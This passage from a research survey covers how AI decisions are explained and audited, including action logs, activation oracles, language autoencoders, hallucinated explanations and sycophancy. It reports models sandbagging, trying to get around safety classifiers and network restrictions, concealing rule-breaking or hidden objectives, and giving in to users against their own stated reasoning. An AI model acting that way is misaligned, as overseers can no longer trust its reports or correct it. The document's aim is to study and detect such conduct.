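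Their objection also applies to the hint experiments, which compare a model's answers to the same question with and without a hint. If a model wavers between two answers, some of the switches would have happened without the hint, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint in those cases isn't unfaithful. Young ran each question once without a hint, at a setting meant to make the output repeatable, which reduces this problem but doesn't measure it. Running both versions of every question many times would show how often the answer switches by chance. If the tests are unreliable, though, they provide weaker evidence both that self-explanations are unfaithful and that they are faithful. The objection applies less to the addition example, which relies on tracing the computation.

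Since faithfulness is so hard to establish, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a self-explanation as an argument that a person can evaluate. A loan officer could do this before deciding, because "her existing debts are high for her income" is worth checking whatever caused the model to write it. The explanation is much less useful to an applicant who has been refused, because she needs to know what to change, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

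### What a log of actions settles

When an agent works in many steps, a log of those steps can be better evidence of what it did than its own account. Suppose the bank's lending agent opens files, queries a credit register, runs an affordability calculator and then refuses the loan. The software that carries out these steps can record each tool call, with its inputs, result and time. The agent doesn't write this log, so it can't add a calculation that never took place. With such a log, o3's users could have seen that no Python program had been run.

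| What the agent tells the applicant | What a complete log can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I read your latest payslip." | Whether the agent opened the file, and what text it received | Whether the payslip affected the decision |
| "The calculator showed you couldn't afford the loan." | The figures the agent entered and the result | Whether the agent would have refused her anyway |
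| "I didn't look at your emails." | That no recorded call opened the mailbox | Whether another tool returned the same information |
| "I refused because your income is too low." | The income figure the agent received | Whether a higher income would have changed the decision |

The first three statements are mostly about events, so a program could check them against the log before the applicant reads them. Checking the third also requires a log that records every route to the mailbox, because otherwise a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent didn't open the mailbox.

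The fourth statement is about cause, and the log can't confirm it. Even a file that the agent opened just before refusing may have made no difference. To find out, the bank could rerun the agent with one document changed. Suppose the agent refuses in 70 of 100 runs with the real payslip and in 40 of 100 with a payslip showing a higher income. Income then clearly affects the agent's decisions, but the bank still can't tell whether this applicant would have been refused anyway. If the bank had run each version only once, it could easily have mistaken chance for an effect.

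People who study AI agents often agree on what an agent did but disagree about why. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Investigators varied the instructions and concluded that the models had almost entirely misunderstood what the user wanted and that self-preservation played little or no part. A critic disagreed about o3, citing a larger set of variations that also tested whether the model responded to the consequences of its performance. Both sides relied on altered reruns, and their conclusions depended on which alterations they used.

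Developers' own reports also mix the two kinds of claim. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Monitoring can establish this, but Anthropic's further claim that the attempts "were aimed at completing the user's task" is an inference about purpose and needs evidence beyond the list of actions.

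The chain of thought, the obvious place to look for that evidence, may be getting less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in how well its reasoning can be monitored. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The notes on Claude Mythos Preview in *Section 4a* give a reason to look inside the model. When the model was breaking rules, researchers regularly found internal representations of rule violation and concealment, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of either.

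## Models trained to answer questions about another model's activations

An activation reader lets a person ask questions in ordinary language about a model's internal state. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of numbers long. The next layer revises these lists and passes them on. By the middle of the network, the list for the last token of a loan application may hold information about the whole application, including conclusions the model never writes down. But the numbers have no labels, so nobody can look up what they mean.

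The traditional tool for reading a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a text's sentiment is positive. Each new question requires a new probe. An activation reader is meant to answer questions that its developers didn't anticipate when they trained it.

### How an activation oracle works

To train a reader, researchers need correct answers, but they don't usually know what a given set of activations represents. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves this by giving the explained model known information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model receives an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The researchers save the activations from that instruction. Another language model writes a question about the assistant's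 style, with an answer that mentions self-assured victory. The reader learns from many such sets of activations, question and answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a broader mix of tasks. Their reader, the activation oracle, is a copy of the explained model with a small set of extra trained weights. For the bank's lending model, it would work like this:

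1. The lending model processes the application, and a program records its activations at one layer, for example for the last ten tokens before the decision.
2. An auditor writes a prompt for the reader. It contains the layer's number, ten placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Does the model expect this applicant to default?"
3. As the reader processes this prompt, the program adds one recorded activation at each placeholder, just after the reader's second layer.
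4. The reader answers in ordinary text.

The reader never receives the application itself. At placeholder *i*, the program combines the reader's own activation *h*<sub>i</sub> with the recorded one, *v*<sub>i</sub>:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with (3, 4) in the reader and (0, 20) from the lending model. The reader's vector has length 5, so the program shrinks the recorded one to (0, 5) and adds it, giving (3, 9). This keeps activations from different layers on a scale the reader can handle, but discards any information in their original length.

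The training set has about a million examples. Some are LatentQA's questions about planted instructions, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the reader gets activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens just before or after them. Any text can supply these examples. Training a reader for a model with 8 billion parameters took only about ten GPU-hours.

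The main tests used models with secrets. In one, 20 copies of Gemma 2 had each learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, yet it named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, Llama 3.3 followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method scored 52 percent. On questions about invented people whose biographies a model had learned, oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 percent of the time.

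Models trained to read activations clearly recover some hidden information, but most of their answers on the harder tests are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

### Descriptions without a question

Anthropic took a different approach in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The writer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation *ĥ* comes to the original *h*. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

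$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means it is perfect. The systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Since the score doesn't reward readable text, the researchers first trained both models on English descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. It was asked to imagine what a language model reading a text would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words.

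In one of their case studies, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. A separate analysis of how features inside the model affected one another supported this account. Someone who read only the model's answer would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

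Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions also contain false details at a substantial rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were right more often than names or supposed quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

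The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. This may be partly because a wrong name can still help the model that rebuilds the activation. For example, the wrong Korean source still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Deleting false but related claims did damage the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but the differences were too noisy to check individual claims this way.

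These error checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model was planning can't be checked this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises the same problem with implausible descriptions. If the text is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, the description is probably wrong about the computation, but nobody can rule out that it's right.

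Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their description writers to answer questions, and found their hallucinated answers harder to recognise. They argue that a question, unlike a request for an open description, gives the writer something to build a false answer around. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one description writer invented a reason about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of a question shifted test scores by about 10 percent in either direction.

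### Finding out where an answer came from

Suppose an auditor asks whether the lending model used the applicant's neighbourhood, and the reader answers yes. The reader may have detected that use in the activations, or it may have based its answer on the question's mention of neighbourhoods and the fact that some lenders consider them. It may also have reconstructed part of the application from the activations and inferred the answer from that text, as an outsider with a copy of the application could. Researchers call this text inversion. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found that these shortcuts are severe and prevalent in existing readers.

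Removing the activations shows how well a reader can do by guessing. In the secret-word task, the reader's prompt is then the same for all 20 words, so the reader can't be right more than one time in 20. For questions with two answers, the order of the answers may matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking a reader whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeating the question with the options reversed, in case the reader favours the last one.

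In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models often said "No" regardless of the question. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, so the activations were affecting the oracle even though its answers didn't show it.

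Text inversion is harder to exclude. Researchers can ask about something that isn't in the text, such as the secret word or the biography of an invented person. An earlier study found that LatentQA readers did barely better than chance on a test using invented biographies. Researchers can also give an ordinary language model the full text and the same question, then compare the answers. Bauer and colleagues did this for questions about why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness with activations from the last 50 tokens, beating the model that had the text, but scored 1.26 with only the final token's activation.

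Bauer and colleagues suspect that the LatentQA training data encourages guessing because its questions require details that the activations may not contain. They replaced these with questions about how the explained model's reasoning would continue, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

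Researchers can also intervene in the explained model and see whether the reader's output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed Claude Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the reader's descriptions mentioned testing more often after a push towards the pattern and less often after a push away from it.

They ran a similar experiment in the other direction. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description captured something the model used, but it supports only the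 central claim about the rhyme. The same description also quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

### Can a reader's confidence be trusted?

An auditor needs to know which of an activation oracle's answers to believe. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of attaching a confidence score to an answer. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task, using 20 words, 100 prompts for the explained model and three phrasings of the question. This gave 6,000 samples for each pairing of method and oracle.

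A score is well calibrated if answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Of the *N* answers, *n*<sub>b</sub> fall in band *b*, where acc<sub>b</sub> is the share that are correct and conf<sub>b</sub> is the average confidence. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 reader wrote 100 almost every time but was right only 21.7 percent of the time, so its error was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783.

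A reader could achieve a low error by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, so the researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the score doesn't help separate the two. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the four readers.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
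|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of 20 listed words | 53.3–64.6 | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement over 20 sampled answers | 21.9–42.9 | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 21.7–43.3 | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 21.7–43.3 | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| A number the reader writes | 21.7–43.3 | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

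If the auditor can list the possible answers, the reader should score each one. This more than doubled the accuracy of two readers. When readers answered freely, they often produced a generic word, such as "secret" or "password", that wasn't among the 20 listed. When the free answer named none of the listed words, scoring the list found the right one in a third to a half of cases. With scoring, at least 90 percent of the more confident half of answers were correct for every reader. But this method always picks something from the list, so if the auditor leaves out the true answer, the result will be wrong.

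Without a list, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question twenty times and measuring confidence by the share of samples that give the most common answer. In one example, where the hidden word was "blue", a reader's stated confidence was 100 percent for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Agreement across samples was 75 percent for the correct answer and 10 percent for the incorrect one. The best amount of sampling randomness differs between readers, but five secret words with known answers were enough to set it.

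An auditor with more labelled examples can instead use the probability the reader assigns to its answer's tokens. Raw probabilities may be too high or too low, so the auditor fits a curve that converts them into the accuracy seen on the labelled examples. This worked about as well as measuring agreement among twenty answers, and it needed only one answer. The confidence score that the reader writes was useless in all these situations. For one reader, it was higher on average when the answer was wrong.

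Filtering by agreement also discards many correct answers. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples shared, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the items remained. Out of 1,000 questions, the auditor would get about 183 correct answers instead of 466, along with only about 11 wrong ones.

These results come from questions with one-word answers. Torrielli and colleagues cite an earlier test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle might answer in all twenty samples that a lending model is "considering the applicant's financial situation", and the auditor would have learned nothing.

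### Readers that lose a word

Because general activation oracles make many mistakes, an auditor might train one specifically on the model under investigation. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that this can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained new oracles on activations from those versions. The results were clearest for models that gave hints and had been trained only on the secret-word game.

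| Whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact word recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94 |
| A model hiding a different word | 71 |
| A model hiding the same word | 35 |

An oracle trained on a model that hid "leaf" had trouble saying "leaf" but could still say "moon", even when the model it was explaining hid both words. The oracles all started from the same ordinary model, so they hadn't inherited the training to avoid the word. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was in the background of all the training activations but was never the answer to a question.

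A simple probe could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. Switching off the oracle's extra weights in its middle layers partly restored the answer. The oracles were also often confident in a wrong word, so a confidence score might not reveal the problem.

Bersia and Gaintseva used one base model and five words. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and it may also depend on the kind of reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a copy of a model with a hidden objective to describe the original's activations, and its descriptions mentioned the objective. Still, an auditor who trains a specialised reader should compare its answers with those of a general one, because a concept missing from the specialised reader's answers could be the one the auditor is looking for.

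### Do readers help auditing agents?

The model's hidden objective was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent investigate the model with different sets of tools. With the description writer, the agent could find the objective without searching the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But when the agent could search just the pretraining documents, it did well without the descriptions, and adding them didn't help.

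*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test and gave weaker results. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With only ordinary chat access, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs.

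Activation oracles were among the best of the five tools for examining the model's internals, and agents that had one beat the chat-only agent on eight of the 14 behaviours. For example, one model had learned a bias against AI regulation from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The agent with an oracle identified the bias in 14 of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 for the chat-only agent.

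The benefit depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the explained model. For models with the stronger training against confessing, the five internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. The best tool overall had another language model write many opening passages for the explained model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0 percent without using activations. Even in the regulation case, two tools of this type succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

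Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent, which may use the tool too little, follow false leads or fail to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. They think this gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when they ran the test. The oracle was probably also less useful because the agent received only its answers to one fixed question about 50 generic prompts, and could not ask its own questions or choose which text to examine. In Anthropic's audit, by contrast, the agent could first get the model to do something odd, such as add chocolate to a recipe, and then read descriptions of the model's activations from that response.

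## Why giving explanations is especially prone to hallucination

There is a general argument that explaining is a risky task for a language model, whatever kind of agent does it. It has four premises:

- People ask for explanations because they can't see the answer themselves, so nobody corrects a wrong one.
- A "why" question takes for granted that there is a reason to tell, and follow-up questions press for more.
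- The usual ways of scoring language models reward a guess over "I don't know".
- A conversation contains many claims, and any of them can be false.

Language models hallucinate in other tasks too. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), they do so mainly when writing open-ended text, and less often when choosing from fixed options. Explanations are open-ended text, but so are summaries, so showing that explanations are more prone to hallucination would take a direct comparison between tasks of similar difficulty. The evidence below instead tests the premises of that claim, some of which hold better than others for current models.

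### The listener can't see the answer

If a language model wrongly tells a loan applicant that her income raised her predicted risk, nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake, whereas a user who runs a faulty program written by the model sees it crash.

Checking a model's answers is slow even for people who, unlike the applicant, have the evidence to read. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested models on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding. Two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check about 120 claims in ten answers about research papers, because they had to read the papers first.

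People also miss errors about things they do know. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. An applicant probably cares more about her loan than these participants cared about unfamiliar text, but she knows far less about the bank's model than they knew about their own choices.

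However, the premise is about the listener, and others can check an explanation too. When an agent describes SHAP values, for example, a program can compare the text with the numbers before the listener reads it. The premise applies fully only to statements that nobody can look up.

### A "why" question presupposes a reason

An applicant who asks "Why did my income count against me?" assumes that it did. In the loan example it didn't, so a good answer has to correct that assumption.

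In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an evidence-based article supporting the claim. Six models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims on average, and 37 to 70 percent when the user demanded an article. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. About 12 percent contained invented evidence, almost always because the user had asked for a text arguing for the claim. A user who requests an explanation is similarly asking the model to support a conclusion, not to check whether it is true.

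Those models date from 2025, and newer ones seem better at catching plain factual errors. In a 2026 test with different questions, four commercial models left out the correction in only 2 to 8 percent of their first replies.

It may be harder for a model to notice that an answer had no reason behind it. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), the researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options. Every run was in the same state at that point, yet the later answers were spread across the options, so the model had not yet made a choice. After naming an option, it still gave a reason that fitted that option, although no such reason had existed. When the researchers supplied a secret choice and a reason in advance, the model reported that reason, so it could pass on a reason that did exist.

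The same can happen with a lending agent that, when run 100 times on one application, refuses it 70 times. If the applicant asks why it refused her this time, part of the true answer is chance. A list of reasons alone would hide that the agent approved the same application in the other 30 runs.

Wu also tested whether models would defend a choice they hadn't made. Fifteen models each picked one of two responses, and the experimenter then thanked them for preferring the other one and asked why. Nine almost always objected, while the other six went along with it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. When the first answer contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false premise 51.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent when the answer included its reasoning. Six models still caught nearly every error without that reasoning, but the weakness matters for systems that delete a model's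 reasoning before the next message.

An agent could check the premises of every question first, but *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that a weak premise checker makes answers to ordinary questions worse. An agent that can run tools has a much better checker, because it can look up the −0.075 for income before it writes anything.

### Follow-up questions add pressure

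An agent that corrects the applicant once may still give in when she disagrees. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who firmly believes something false and argues for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false claim outright as its own view. The later columns include the models that were wrong from the start.

| Model | No correction in first reply (%) | Collapsed by turn 5 (%) | Collapsed by turn 25 (%) |
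|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 |

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, then gave in at turn 12. In its reasoning, the model called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed where a model gave in. More knowledge wouldn't have prevented these errors, so a stronger model isn't obviously safer here.

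The simulated user argued for 25 turns, which few applicants would do, so the figures for turn 5 are more relevant. It also chose a new tactic each time, which worked better than following a script. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, although it agreed with a human on 88 percent of a sample. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a weakening position, and someone who has just been refused a loan may make one without intending it as a tactic.

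How a user pushes back also matters. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares eleven frontier models and finds that their ranking when the user states an opposing opinion is almost unrelated to their ranking when the user only questions the answer. A model that keeps its explanation when a user says "I think it was my income" could still abandon it when asked "Are you sure?"

The agent should still change its answer when the user gives a valid reason. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark in which the user never gives one, so every change of answer counts as a failure. If the applicant points out that the bank recorded her income wrongly, the agent should rerun its analysis. An agent that runs tools can distinguish a corrected payslip from displeasure fairly easily, because only the payslip changes the inputs.

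### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess because the tests used to evaluate them reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average by guessing, which is more than zero however small *p* is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

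Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The average score for guessing becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The following example uses a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
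|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Questions about explanations especially encourage guessing. If the applicant asks whether her income raised or lowered her risk, a random guess is right half the time, and a guess based on how banks usually treat income will often do better.

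The same researchers also trace hallucination to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. The reason a particular applicant was refused a loan doesn't appear in the training data at all. Without a tool result or some access to its own processing, an agent can only infer the reason from what it knows about lending in general.

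Fan and colleagues found that partial knowledge can be worse than none. Their models answered "I don't know" more often about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that real items leave faint traces in the training data, which make a guess worthwhile. Explaining a loan decision is probably more like answering questions about an obscure painting, because the model has learned a lot about loans and can always generate some explanation.

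Scoring can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models of late 2025 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if its answers conflicted. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, which would make the model look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When each error lost a point, the safeguard raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28.

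The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing to answer anything.

Models have improved a lot since then, though unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a knowledge test that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original version in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67 out of 100, on a revised question set that lowers most models' scores. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 12 percent incorrectly. That is more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For two Gemini 4 models, that share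 was only 4 percent.

Current models can therefore hold back, but the one with the best net score still guesses often. A penalty of one point per error favours guessing. With a nine-point penalty, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score roughly −30. That penalty may be closer to the right one when a false explanation could lead an applicant to turn down other offers.

Training can change this incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

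### How errors add up over a conversation

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of an input's effect correctly 98.6 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, a letter that stated three directions would get them all right with probability 0.986³, or about 96 percent. A long conversation that stated thirty would get them all right with probability 0.986³⁰, or about 66 percent, so about a third of such conversations would include at least one wrong direction.

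But errors aren't independent, partly because some applicants' results are harder to explain than others. Language models tend to reverse the direction of an effect when it is unexpected, so the mistakes concentrate on people with surprising records. Suppose one applicant in ten has such a record, and the overall error rate is still 1.4 percent.

| Applicants | Share (%) | Directions stated wrongly (%) | Chance that all thirty are right (%) |
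|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 90 | 0.2 | 94 |
| Surprising records | 10 | 12.2 | 2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 1.4 | 85 |

In this invented case, 85 percent of conversations contain no error, which is much better than 66 percent. But people with surprising records hear between three and four false directions on average, and nearly all of them hear at least one. A bank that looked only at its overall error rate wouldn't notice that these errors are concentrated in one group.

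Errors also carry over into later answers, because the agent reads its earlier answers before writing the next. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces at least 70 percent of the errors in its multi-turn tests to the model's previous responses. When Fan and colleagues asked about law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because the user's requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

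A loan applicant's questions usually narrow from the whole decision to her income and then to a specific amount. If the agent answers each question from its own previous explanation, it treats an early mistake in wording as evidence for later answers. Running a new analysis for each question can keep the mistake from affecting them.

### Can follow-up questions expose the errors?

Conversation should make errors easier to catch, because the answer to a second question can reveal that the first answer was wrong. If the agent tells the applicant that her income raised her risk and later that a higher income would have raised it further, she may notice the inconsistency.

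*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes a model that kept to an earlier answer when it was shown as the model's own, but not when the researchers attributed it to another model. An agent may therefore defend a false explanation consistently, in which case its consistency is little evidence that the explanation is true. A change of answer is also little evidence if the user pushed for it. When Wu openly pressured models to abandon a preference they had just stated, the median model did so 91 percent of the time.

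These results suggest that a bank should ask a fresh copy of the model the follow-up questions, in neutral words, and present the first answer as somebody else's. The applicant can't easily do this herself, and two copies with the same expectations could still give the same false reason.

Better evidence helps more, but an agent can misreport that too. In tests by Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60 percent without web search and 30 percent with it. On the research questions, search cut incorrect references from 39 to 7 percent, but claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 84 to 30 percent. With search, the model found the right paper more reliably than it reported what was in it. Stronger models hallucinated less, with GPT-5.2 at 59 percent and the small GPT-5-nano at 85 percent. The questions were deliberately obscure, so these rates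 are weak evidence of how often an agent would misread a short table of SHAP values.

### Which agents the argument hits hardest

Agents that explain their own outputs are the most prone to hallucination. Neither the applicant nor the bank can look up the true reason, and there may not be a single one. Scoring that discourages guesses is also difficult to apply, because it is hard to penalise a false reason without knowing the true one. When the applicant asks a follow-up question, the agent's main evidence may be the explanation it has just written.

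Some self-explanations can still be tested. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, took cases where a model said it rejected an option because its profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death, then added the fact and asked again. Across six open models, this shifted the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 and a wide uncertainty range (1.54 to 8.26), so the stated reasons had some connection to the choices. But the irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the rejected option than on one the model hadn't mentioned, which means that drawing attention to an option made a difference too. A bank could run the same kind of test if its lending agent blamed a missing payslip, but not if the agent gave a vague reason such as "your overall profile".

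Activation readers are somewhat less exposed, because their users are usually researchers, who can repeat their questions and test the reader on planted secrets.

The argument applies least to an agent that runs tools and has its statements checked by a program. The right answer is in a table, a false premise is easy to detect, and the agent can run a new analysis for each follow-up question. These protections don't cover claims that go beyond the agent's results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such a claim when it recommended an 18-month loan, and it was guessing much as an agent explaining its own outputs would.

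## What data and rewards could train an explaining agent

An explaining agent has to say true things about a model in a way its listener can follow, and training data that teaches both is hard to find. Recorded conversations show how people explain things well, but almost none are about an AI system. When researchers know why a model produced an output, they usually have numbers rather than conversations. Question-parsing datasets, such as the one behind TalkToModel, only teach an agent which analysis to run. The table compares five kinds of data for training an agent to write the answers.

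| Training data | What it can teach | What someone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations between people | When to simplify, ask or go deeper | Whether the listener seemed to understand |
| Conversations written by a language model | How to answer many kinds of question | General claims about explanation tools |
| Decisions based on weights the researchers chose | How to report what influenced a decision | Each reported weight |
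| Experiments on the explained model | What a change to the input or activations would do | Each predicted result |
| Narratives screened against a tool's output | How to put numbers into words | Agreement with the tool |

### Learning the manner from people

In Wired magazine's video series *5 Levels*, an expert explains one subject to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) presents a corpus of 65 of these conversations on 13 subjects, such as blockchain and sleep. Five annotators labelled each of the 1,550 turns by topic, type of utterance (such as a check question) and role in the explanation (such as testing what the listener already knows).

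The experts used 14 percent of their turns to test prior knowledge and 7 percent to test understanding. Statements that gave information rose from 34 percent of turns with children to 53 percent with colleagues, while check questions became rarer. Later work reuses the series. *Conversations as a Source for Teaching Scientific Concepts at Different Education Levels* (2024) uses 25 episodes as examples of teaching, and *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) uses a version with new labels from three annotators.

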